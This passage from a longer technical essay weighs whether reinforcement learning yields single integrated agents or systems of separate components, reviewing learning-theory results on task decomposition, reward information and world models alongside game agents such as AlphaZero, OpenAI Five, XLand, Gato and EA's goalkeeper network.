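To see why, suppose that the half-trained network classifies 55% of slopes correctly. The final label depends on all the slopes together, so training the network on one image's slope means relying on its estimates of the others. With two images, there is one other estimate, which is right 55% of the time. With three, there are two, and their combination is right only 50.5% of the time. The push in the right direction is then a tenth as strong, and random variation between examples easily hides it. For an idealised version of the task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer shrinks exponentially with *k*. This holds for any network architecture, so a larger network wouldn't help.

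The signal fades so fast because the label depends on whether the number of upward slopes is even or odd. If the label had been the number itself, each upward slope would have added one to it, whatever the other images showed. Practical tasks tend to fall between these two cases. For example, a delivery robot that steers badly will arrive late even if it reads the map well, but good steering earns it no reward if it always heads for the wrong street.

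*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that labels for the intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. In its main example, the learner gets a string of bits, half of which are relevant, and has to report whether the number of 1s among the relevant bits is odd or even. It isn't told which bits are relevant, and for a string of 32 there are about 600 million possible sets. The intermediate labels give the answer for pairs of relevant bits, then for pairs of pairs, and so on. Each step is easy to learn because it depends on only two earlier values.

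With these labels, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input a piece at a time) learns the task in a number of training steps that grows polynomially with *d*. Without them, ordinary gradient descent on the full data needs exponentially many steps. Wies and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. A Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learned nothing about the 32-bit task after two million steps without the intermediate labels, but learned it easily with them. They then extended the proof to every task a computer can perform in polynomial time, by writing the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates and labelling each gate's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn some of these tasks from final answers alone.

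It is generous to assume that somebody can label every step, because a teacher who can do that already knows a method for the task, and nobody knows one for witty conversation. Wies and colleagues left open whether a few labels would be enough, and noted that it is still unclear which tasks need to be decomposed at all.

Their theorem also supports decomposition in a narrower sense than Drexler's. They trained one network on all the steps together, so only the training data separated the steps. An overseer could check each intermediate result, because the network writes it out, but would have no separate component to remove or replace.

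### What the missing steps cost

More recent work compares how many examples training needs with and without the intermediate steps, for models that apply one rule repeatedly, as a language model does when it writes one word after another. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for any family of rules with limited flexibility, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps if training shows every step. If training shows only the final answer, the number can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but no faster. A thousand-step task might then need a thousand times as many examples. In some cases, though, the final answer is easier to learn than the steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that take many examples to tell apart but all give the same answer after two applications,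 so there is nothing to learn about the final answer.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a general limit for tasks with *M* steps, each with two possible outcomes:

$$m_{\text{final}}(\varepsilon)\le\frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(1+m_{\text{steps}}(\varepsilon/24)\Bigr)$$

Here *m*<sub>final</sub> and *m*<sub>steps</sub> are the numbers of examples needed to reach a given error rate from final answers and from complete steps. This result is less reassuring for end-to-end training than it looks, because the procedure in the proof tries every possible way of filling in the missing steps. For 100 examples of ten steps each there are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways, far too many for any computer to try. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) points to a similar hardness result, that learning from final answers can be computationally infeasible even when each step is a simple linear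 rule that is easy to learn from complete steps.

So the final answers often contain enough information to determine the rule, and the difficulty is in finding it. Shah predicts that integrated systems win once data, model size and computing power pass some threshold. For the hardest of these tasks, however, the computing threshold may be exponentially high, beyond the reach of any realistic growth in computing power.

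RL on final answers can still succeed if the training examples vary in difficulty. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a model that receives the jumbled links of two chains and a starting point on one of them. The model can write down points along the way, but it earns a reward only for reaching the correct end. For a simplified one-layer Transformer, they proved that RL leads the model to follow the chain link by link if enough examples start close to the end. The method it learns then works on longer chains. Without these easy examples, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. The developer therefore has to supply easy cases, but this is much less demanding than labelling every step.

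Rewarding only the final answer need not produce an opaque method. The model could have received almost the same reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain, but it learned the direct route, which anyone can read in its output. The task favoured a readable method, though, because a Transformer of fixed depth cannot solve it without writing down intermediate steps, and the only useful steps are points on the chain.

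### The Average Trap

A network could learn each of many tasks without difficulty and still do them badly together. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that a single model trained on unlike tasks must perform worse than a set of specialists. They recommend teams of specialised agents as a path to general AI. If α<sub>k</sub> is the weight given to task *k*, *L*<sub>k</sub> is the loss on that task (a measure of error) and θ<sub>k</sub>\* are the network weights that suit it best, then the lowest total loss of the shared network is approximately

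$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta^*)\approx\sum_k\alpha_kL_k(\theta_k^*)+\frac12\sum_k\alpha_k(\theta^*-\theta_k^*)^{\top}H_k(\theta^*-\theta_k^*)$$

The first sum is what the specialists achieve. The second is a penalty for sharing weights, where *H*<sub>k</sub> measures how steeply the loss on task *k* rises as the weights move away from their best values for that task. The penalty is positive whenever the tasks have different best weights. Liao and colleagues call it the Average Trap.

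Suppose a network with a single weight θ has a loss of (θ − 1)² on one task and (θ + 1)² on another, and the two tasks are equally important. The average loss is θ² + 1, which has a minimum of 1 at θ = 0. If each task had its own network, with θ = 1 for the first and θ = −1 for the second, both losses would be 0.

This network cannot solve both tasks because it has no input that identifies the task. It outputs θ every time, although one task requires +1 and the other −1. If the network instead receives a task sign *s*, which is +1 for the first task and −1 for the second, and outputs θ*s*, the losses become (θ − 1)² and (−θ + 1)², which are the same function. The formula still holds, but the penalty is now zero because both tasks have the same best weight, θ = 1, which solves them both.

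Large networks can usually identify the task from its input, because a request for a translation looks nothing like a view of a road. Liao and colleagues themselves define real-world tasks as having inputs on distinct surfaces. A large enough network could contain a copy of every specialist and a switch that selects among them, so one setting of its weights would suit every task. The proof by Liao and colleagues also assumes that the loss on each task curves upward in every direction around its best weights. But in a network with more weights than it needs, many settings typically suit a task equally well, and two tasks conflict only if no setting suits both.

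Liao and colleagues reply that real loss surfaces are irregular, but that the conclusion holds as long as the tasks' gradients conflict. Conflicting gradients can slow training, and researchers have measured this interference in agents trained on many games, but this doesn't prove that the finished network must compromise between tasks. There is a real penalty when the network is too small for all its tasks or the input leaves the task ambiguous. The penalty is smaller for related tasks, and in the paper's extension it falls in proportion to the structure the tasks share, reaching zero when they share everything.

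The paper's larger claim is that specialists need exponentially less data. To reach an error of ε, a single learner covering a *D*-dimensional input space needs about ε<sup>−D</sup> examples, while *K* specialists covering *d* dimensions each need about *K*<sup>d</sup>ε<sup>−d</sup>. With four unrelated tasks of five dimensions each, *D* is 20. For an error of 0.1, the single learner needs 10<sup>20</sup> examples and the specialists need about 10<sup>8</sup>.

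Most of this gap comes from the different information each side is given. The specialists have a router that assigns each input to one of them with almost no overhead. The single learner is given no structure to exploit, so it has to learn about the whole 20-dimensional space, including the vast regions where no task has any inputs. Even a very crude single learner could avoid that by storing all the examples and copying the answer from the most similar one. If the tasks' inputs are well separated, the most similar example will soon belong to the right task, and the error will fall at the five-dimensional rate without a router.

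Liao and colleagues estimate routing errors separately. With a neural router, the rate of wrong choices grows with √(*K*/*N*), where *N* is the number of examples used to train the router, so ample data makes it small. But if a router can distinguish the tasks easily, so can the early layers of a single network. Liao and colleagues cite the success of mixture-of-experts models as support for their theory, but acknowledge that developers train the router in such a model end to end with the rest. Their argument therefore supports specialisation more than it supports separate agents. Specialised parts can develop inside one trained network, although an engineer may not be able to recognise them.

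### How little a reward can teach

RL faces a further limit, because its rewards carry so little information. If an episode ends in pass or fail, and the learner passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is the entropy of the result, which measures how unpredictable it is. At a 50% success rate an episode yields one bit. At 1% it yields 0.081 bits, so a million episodes yield about 81,000 bits, or ten kilobytes. At one success in a million, the same million episodes yield about 21 bits in total.

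For comparison, suppose that a learner must match 20,000 words of an unfamiliar language to 20,000 English words using only pass-or-fail rewards. Specifying the correct matching takes about 257,000 bits, three times what a million episodes provide at a 1% success rate, and the matching doesn't include grammar or knowledge of the world. A finer-grained reward helps only to a limited extent, since even a score with a thousand possible values carries at most ten bits.

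A pretrained model avoids much of this problem. It has already learned the words, so the reward only has to select among things it can do. It also succeeds more often at the start, which makes each episode more informative. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports an experiment that fits this account. Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter language model by RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The researchers therefore expected that they could leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on with three million parameters. This worked as well as training the full model. They also calculated that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits of reward during its entire RL run.

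Pretraining works on a much larger scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 can store about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits in its weights, or roughly three bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. That capacity is more than five million times the reward information in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, though the comparison is loose because storage capacity is not the same as knowledge.

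These figures make it puzzling that RL improves language models so quickly, sometimes within ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, suggests that the few bits in a reward are more useful because they concern exactly what the developer wants. Most of the information in pretraining concerns incidental details, such as which of two synonyms an author chose. The essay's evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. On this account, RL barely changes or slightly worsens performance on tasks it doesn't reward, and it could not teach a model language from scratch.

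The bound limits only what an agent can learn from the reward, not what it can learn from its observations. A single compressed camera image of ten kilobytes holds about as many bits as the rewards from that million episodes. How much the agent learns from its observations depends on the training method. The basic policy-gradient formula multiplies every update by the return, so a robot whose trips all earn zero learns nothing from what it saw. If developers also train the network to predict its next observation, it can learn from every trip. Glasmachers noted in 2017 that RL had successfully trained flexible vision networks despite the limited and sometimes delayed information in the reward.

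An agent could therefore acquire broad knowledge without human text. But it would learn mostly from observation, and the reward would mainly determine how it used that knowledge. This weakens the claim that breadth comes from RL itself, at least when the reward is a single pass-or-fail signal.

### Competence requires a model of the world

A theorem from Google DeepMind lends more support to integration. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They also proved that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices.

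The proof works by offering the agent bets, without looking inside its network. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's wheels slip on a wet kerb. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and then slip on at most *k* of its next 20 attempts at the kerb, or turn right first and then slip on more than *k*. A competent robot will choose the likelier option, and its first turn shows its choice. Repeating the test with different values of *k* shows where the choice switches. If it switches at about 7, the chance of slipping is about 7 in 20, or 35%.

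If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* successive parts, and always achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no model, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover one from its choices.

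The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe a finite environment and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent is competent across the whole set of goals, although the proof uses only a small subset. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. These agents had learned from records of random movement through the environment, so their knowledge also came from observation.

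Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. The extension still requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing the true state. Delay also carries no penalty in the proof, so the best strategy after the first choice can be to act at random until the required situations occur. Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the result false.

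On breadth, the theorem favours Ngo's view that many tasks use the same faculties. Once an agent has an accurate model of an environment, it can in principle use it to plan for any other goal there, so learning enough tasks could make many more possible. But Richens and colleagues assume broad competence and don't show that RL produces it. Their result also doesn't depend on architecture. A collection of services with a manager also maps situations and goals to actions, so if it were competent enough it would contain a model too, perhaps spread across several services.

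The result is encouraging for the oversight of opaque systems, since an overseer can extract knowledge from a network without understanding its weights. Richens and colleagues hope to use the extracted models of the environment to check an agent's plans. However, these models don't show how the agent stores its knowledge or whether it uses that knowledge to plan, and they give an engineer no separate part to test or replace. The method also requires much more computation as the environment grows. Their small environment has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, while one with a million states and five actions would have five trillion.

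### What theory leaves to experiment

Training may not find a good setting of the weights even if one exists. A network that uses the task sign can escape the Average Trap, but a large network starts from random weights and has to learn to distinguish its tasks while their gradients still conflict. Whether it succeeds may depend on the order of the tasks, the scale of their rewards and the size of the network.

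The strongest results for decomposition come from even-or-odd problems, and how closely practical tasks resemble these is also an empirical question. A developer can test this by training the same system with and without intermediate labels and checking whether the gap grows as the task gets longer. Easy examples might close much of the gap, as they do for the chains. The limit on reward information applies to each episode, and simulators can run billions of episodes, so we cannot work out from that limit how broad an agent trained from scratch would become.

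## Agents trained by reinforcement learning alone

Most of the well-known agents that learned by RL from scratch play games. A game has a built-in reward, and a computer can play it billions of times, which helps make up for how little an agent learns from each episode. If end-to-end RL tends to produce broad, undivided systems, that tendency should appear first in games. For each agent, the answer to Drexler's question depends on whether one network handled every task, how much structure people built around it, and how well it performed on tasks outside its training.

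### Champions of a single game

DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent set the pattern of using separate weights for each game. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) note in *A Generalist Agent* that researchers mostly kept to this pattern afterwards, including those who built the best board-game programs.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Hand-written code searches a tree of possible moves and replies, guided by a network that estimates which moves are worth exploring and who is winning. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the eventual winner. As the network improves, the search finds better moves for it to learn from.

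Its successor, MuZero, keeps the search but isn't given the rules, so it has to learn how each game works. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and learns to predict from it what matters for planning. MuZero remained superhuman at the board games and achieved the best results to date on Atari.

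This is a small case of what Shah predicted, because training produced a part of the system that people had previously written. It also made the system more opaque, since the numbers in MuZero's hidden state have no given meaning, whereas anyone can look up the rules of chess. But the search remained a separate piece of code, because agents that did not plan with a model were still "far from the state of the art" in chess and Go.

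DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It began by imitating recorded human games and then improved by reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, including earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained separate agents for the game's three races. AlphaStar therefore did not learn from reward alone, and it was not a single network for the whole game.

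OpenAI Five came closer to one undivided network mastering a complicated world. It played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls a hero. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which the agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used one network with about 159 million weights and ran five copies of it, each with an extra input identifying its hero. A single memory layer held 84% of the weights, and nobody divided the network into parts for fighting, gathering gold and defending.

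After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned.

People designed several parts of the system around the network. Hand-written scripts bought the heroes' items and controlled the courier that delivers them. The network received about 16,000 numbers describing the scene instead of the pixels on the screen. Its reward covered victory and also events such as collecting resources and losing characters, and Berner and colleagues found these extra signals important for successful training. The finished agent could play only Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

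The project also shows how much work it takes to maintain an undivided network. The developers changed the agent about once every two weeks, either because the game's publisher had altered the rules or because they wanted to add an observation or adjust the reward. Starting again would have taken months, and they found it hard to pick out which weights to carry over, so they developed a method they called surgery, which produces a network with a different shape that at first behaves like the old one. For example, an engineer can add an input whose connections all start at zero, so that the input has no effect until training changes them. The team performed more than 20 of these operations, and switched to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. Engineers can therefore keep an undivided network up to date, but they do it by continuing to train the whole network,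 whereas the makers of a structured system could replace a component.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes DreamerV3, the most general algorithm in this section. It learned more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, with the same settings throughout. It outperformed methods that specialists had tuned for particular domains. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-made sequence of practice tasks.

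DreamerV3 consists of three networks. A world model predicts what will follow from an action, a critic estimates the reward still to come, and an actor chooses what to do. Each has its own training objective, and the actor practises on sequences that the world model imagines. Much of the work went into handling rewards and observations of very different sizes. One remedy was to have networks predict a compressed version of large quantities:

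$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so the same setting can work for a game that awards single points and one that awards thousands.

An engineer can name the job of each network in DreamerV3, but these jobs are stages of decision-making, not application-level tasks. No part corresponds to mining iron or crossing a river, so the agent is still undifferentiated in Drexler's sense. But it is not broad, because Hafner and colleagues trained a new agent for each task and left building a single world model for all domains to future work.

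| System | Sets of weights | What people built in | What one trained agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent (2015) | One per game | Little beyond the network design | One Atari game |
| AlphaZero | One per game | Rules and tree search | One board game |
| MuZero | One per game | Tree search | One board or Atari game |
| AlphaStar | One per race | Human games to imitate and a league of opponents | StarCraft II as one race |
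| OpenAI Five | One for all five heroes | Detailed rewards, scripts and processed observations | Dota 2 with 17 heroes |
| DreamerV3 | One per task | Three networks with separate objectives | One task |

### Learning a game or memorising it

Even within one game, an agent can get a high score from a very narrow skill, such as memorising a route when the obstacles always come in the same order. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with randomly generated levels. They trained separate agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on levels they had never seen.

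Agents that trained on few levels did much worse on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels also improved the score on the training levels, which is unusual in machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set contains enough easy levels to help the agent progress to the hard ones. Easy examples play a similar role in Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof about following chains.

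In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and advanced only when they completed one, roughly as in an Atari game. They became competent at the early levels and seemed to make steady progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a Procgen competition, criticises the Atari benchmark for not requiring meaningful generalisation. A high score on an Atari game is therefore weak evidence of general skill even at that game.

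Agents with four times as many channels in each layer, and so about 16 times as many weights, also learned faster and coped better with new levels. The small network design from the 2015 Atari work almost completely failed to learn. This agrees with Shah's expectation that capacity helps integrated systems, but a larger network still needs varied training levels. An agent can earn the same reward by memorising routes as by real skill until there are too many levels to memorise, so RL encourages it to generalise only as far as its training tasks vary.

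### Sharing one network among many games

In *Policy Distillation* (2015), DeepMind researchers trained one network on several Atari games by ordinary RL, telling it which game it was playing and giving each game its own output layer. Performance suffered, which the paper attributes to interference between the games' policies, differences in reward scale and the instability of the learning method. The researchers instead trained a specialist for each game by RL, then trained one network to imitate all the specialists. A specialist's action probabilities lie between 0 and 1 in every game, so games with larger scores can't dominate training.

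Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, the paper that Drexler cited on interference, let the tasks influence one another through a shared policy while they were still learning. If π<sub>i</sub> is the policy for task *i* and π<sub>0</sub> is the shared policy, training maximises

$$J=\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(R_i(a_t,s_t)-c_{\mathrm{KL}}\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}-c_{\mathrm{Ent}}\log\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

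where *R*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for taking action *a*<sub>t</sub> in situation *s*<sub>t</sub>. The next term charges a task policy for choosing actions that the shared policy considers unlikely. If a task policy is certain of an action to which the shared policy gives 50%, the charge is 0.69 times *c*<sub>KL</sub>. If the shared policy gives it only 1%, the charge is 4.6 times *c*<sub>KL</sub>. The last term encourages the agent to keep trying different actions. A task can still depart from common practice, but only when the extra reward justifies the charge.

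Teh and colleagues compared this method with separate agents and with one fully shared network on three sets of tasks in 3D environments. On the first two sets, eight similar mazes and four navigation tasks, their method learned faster and scored higher than either alternative. The fully shared network was unstable on the mazes. It learned well in some runs, but in others it failed or improved and then got worse. The third set was eight games of laser tag, which differed far more in their maps, opponents and required skills. On these games, separate agents did better than the shared network, and their method was not significantly better than separate agents.

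These results support Drexler's view that the value of sharing depends on how much the tasks have in common. Laser-tag games with the same controls have much more in common than driving and conversation do, so the lack of a clear gain from sharing across the games is a bad sign for combining driving and conversation by RL. But the result came from small networks trained with 2017 methods, and a year later researchers found a simple remedy for part of the problem.

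Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one network on 57 Atari games and dealt directly with the reward scales. For each game, their method keeps a running mean μ<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub> of the returns, and learns from the rescaled return

$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where *G* is the return from an episode or part of one. Suppose that one game pays about 10,000 points with a standard deviation of 2,000, and another pays about 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Returns of 12,000 and 12 then both become 1 and have a similar influence on the weights. The averages have to keep changing because the agent's scores rise as it learns.

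On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the agent's median score across the 57 games was 59.7% without rescaling and 110.7% with it. Both figures come from training with clipped rewards, a common shortcut that limits the size of each reward but can make an agent prefer many small gains to a few large ones. With the games' original rewards, rescaling raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0%. Hessel and colleagues believed theirs was the first single agent to pass the human median on the full set.

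Much of the interference in these games therefore came from how rewards entered the training procedure, not from deep conflict between the skills. The agent also received no label for the game and had to identify it from the screen. Liao and colleagues' Average Trap would have held it back if the games had been indistinguishable. Still, the agent scored below the median of 110.7% on half of the games, and the experiment didn't test it on a game outside the 57 it trained on. The experiment showed that many skills can share a network, which is a weaker result than showing that one skill helps with another.

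### Training for variety in XLand

In its next large projects, DeepMind aimed for agents that could handle unfamiliar tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A player earns reward for every moment its goal is satisfied, and other players may have conflicting goals. The final agent trained on about 700,000 different games.

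Ordinary RL on a fixed mixture of these tasks did not work, because most tasks were too hard or too easy for a new agent to learn from. Stooke and colleagues continually filtered the tasks to suit the agent's current ability. They trained populations of agents in five generations, each of which began by imitating the best agent of the generation before. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for alternately achieving a goal and undoing it, which encouraged them to interact with their surroundings. Without the filter and this reward, the early agents learned nothing useful. In a later experiment that removed several components in turn, removing the filter cut the score by about 65%.

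The researchers tested the final agent on tasks excluded from its training. It earned some reward on 95% of them, and the rest were impossible for a human too. Its median score was 112% on a scale set by a fixed group of other agents, so the score doesn't show that it outplayed people. On separate hand-made tasks, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, it kept its goal satisfied for an average of 585 out of 900 time steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible result.

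One of these tests placed a target on a high ledge with no ramp, which the level generator never did. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a tool, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp, or may just have had a habit of disturbing things when nothing else worked. In either case, it recognised and used a solution it had not seen in training, and no agent in the table had done anything comparable outside its own game.

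*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports on a successor, AdA, which had to discover rules by experiment. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA gets several attempts at a task, but its weights stay fixed, so it can improve only by using its memory of those attempts. Training had rewarded it for doing this.

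*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that further attempts improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. AdA kept improving over as many as 13 attempts, although its training had never allowed more than six. On 30 hand-made tasks, its median score rose about as steeply with practice as human players' did, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA could also solve some tasks that the players could not, probably because those tasks required intricate control.

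Larger networks adapted better, with the greatest gains on the tasks where performance was weakest. Networks also adapted better when they could draw on 25 billion training tasks instead of 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the extra tasks. Shah and Sutton would expect this, since more capacity and more experience produced a broader agent with no new hand-written skills. But the single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, which would take more than a century at normal speed, and it learned with the help of a smaller agent that RL had already trained.

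XLand and AdA are the best evidence in this record that RL without human examples can produce one broad network, but their range is limited. Every XLand task has the same controls and physics, and the objects in the first version came in four shapes and three colours. AdA failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. Human players managed it. People had built the breadth into the task generator, and the agents acquired most of it. These results are consistent with Silver and colleagues' claim that reward is enough in a rich environment, but someone must still supply an environment as rich as the competence they want.

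### Generalists that learn from recordings

Gato, which Reed and colleagues built at DeepMind, handled a much wider range of tasks with one set of 1.2 billion weights. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On a scale where random play scores 0% and an expert scores 100%, it scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

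Gato is weak evidence about RL because it learned by imitation. It learned to predict the recorded actions of specialist agents, many of them trained by RL, and it also trained on text and captioned images. Supervised learning combined the agents' skills in one network, as in *Policy Distillation*. Reed and colleagues say RL could in principle train such a network too, but they didn't try it.

Gato's results are still useful for measuring what skills gain from sharing a network. Reed and colleagues excluded four tasks from training and then taught them to a smaller version of Gato from a limited number of demonstrations. Pretraining on all the remaining data gave the best results on two simulated control tasks, one of which was swinging a pole upright. Pretraining on only text and images made no difference to the pole task and hurt performance on the other. The same text and images helped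 in a 3D foraging task, where the scenes looked more natural. None of the pretraining helped with the Atari game Boxing, where a network that started from random weights seemed to do better. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the other data.

The gain was much larger on the real robot. All the recordings of the block-stacking task showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. The researchers collected 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, added some simulated ones, and trained Gato further. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

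Sharing one network across tasks also hurt performance at this size. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, but the same design trained on Atari alone did so on 44. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger network to narrow the gap. Transfer was therefore stronger than Drexler thought, but not dependable. It was strongest between tasks that shared a robot and a camera view, and absent for Boxing.

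Some more recent game agents rely on recordings or pretrained models, whereas DreamerV3 learned from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which was trained for the Minecraft diamond task using only a fixed set of recorded play, without practising in the game. The paper motivates this restriction with robotics, where a half-trained robot can be dangerous and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers labelled 20 tasks in the recordings and wrote a fixed sequence of prompts to lead the agent through them to the diamond. Dreamer 4 therefore uses more human data than DreamerV3 and relies more on people to divide the task into steps.

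DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, follows instructions in a variety of 3D games. It is built around Gemini, Google's pretrained model, and uses Gemini's language and general knowledge in every game, so its range is not evidence of how broad an agent becomes through RL alone.

### Why game studios keep the components

Nearly all these agents play games. Game studios have used RL agents to test games before release, but they still write most computer-controlled characters by hand. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), who work at Electronic Arts, explain why and argue for using RL to improve single components of a hand-written system.

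Their first example is the goalkeeper in the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. A hand-written program switches the goalkeeper between states such as positioning and saving, and the positioning state had grown into many smaller states that were hard to maintain. The researchers replaced the positioning state with one network of about 300,000 weights and kept the rest of the program. The new goalkeeper had a 10% higher save ratio, and testers found its movement more believable.

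In *Battlefield 6*, a trained network moved soldiers around obstacles while existing code handled aiming and shooting. A soldier using the network won 11 of 20 duels against one controlled entirely by hand-written code. This is no clear improvement in strength, but the movement looked more natural, which was the aim.

The preference for components comes partly from the way studios work. A game changes daily during development, so a developer needs to start training in the evening and have a new agent the next morning. Training the goalkeeper network took up to four days until the researchers cut it to about 12 hours. The network also has to run on the weakest supported console. The goalkeeper had 200 microseconds for each decision, including gathering its observations, and used 170.

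The studio also wants to be able to fix the goalkeeper within hours if players discover a trick that always beats it. The researchers could do this in two to four hours by training the existing network further, but repeated corrections increase the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. If each behaviour has its own network, a correction puts only that behaviour at risk. Designers also want direct control over how a character acts, and an unbeatable opponent may be no fun to play against.

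This is evidence for the economic half of Drexler's argument. Sestini and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end agents have beaten professional players, but consider them often impractical for production because of the research effort and training time. Their case study doesn't show that a single network would play worse, and a console has unusually limited resources for running one. The goalkeeper also fits Shah's idea of a moving frontier, because one network replaced a whole group of hand-written states. Whether future networks replace more of them may depend on training methods. Sestini and colleagues mention robotics work in which training several components together improved the result, but describe joint training inside a partly hand-written system as an unsolved problem.

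### New attempts to learn from experience

Two young companies are pursuing much broader agents that learn mainly from their own experience. One is David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects large language models as the way forward. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*).

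Several of its new senior staff worked on the experiments described above. Wojciech Czarnecki co-wrote *Distral*, the reward-rescaling paper and the XLand paper, and Lasse Espeholt also worked on reward rescaling. Junhyuk Oh, who led the RL work on AlphaStar, will run RL at the company. They know at first hand how much AlphaStar depended on human games and XLand on its task generator. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product" when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June 2026. The September announcement that Kahn covered was about new staff and did not present a trained system.

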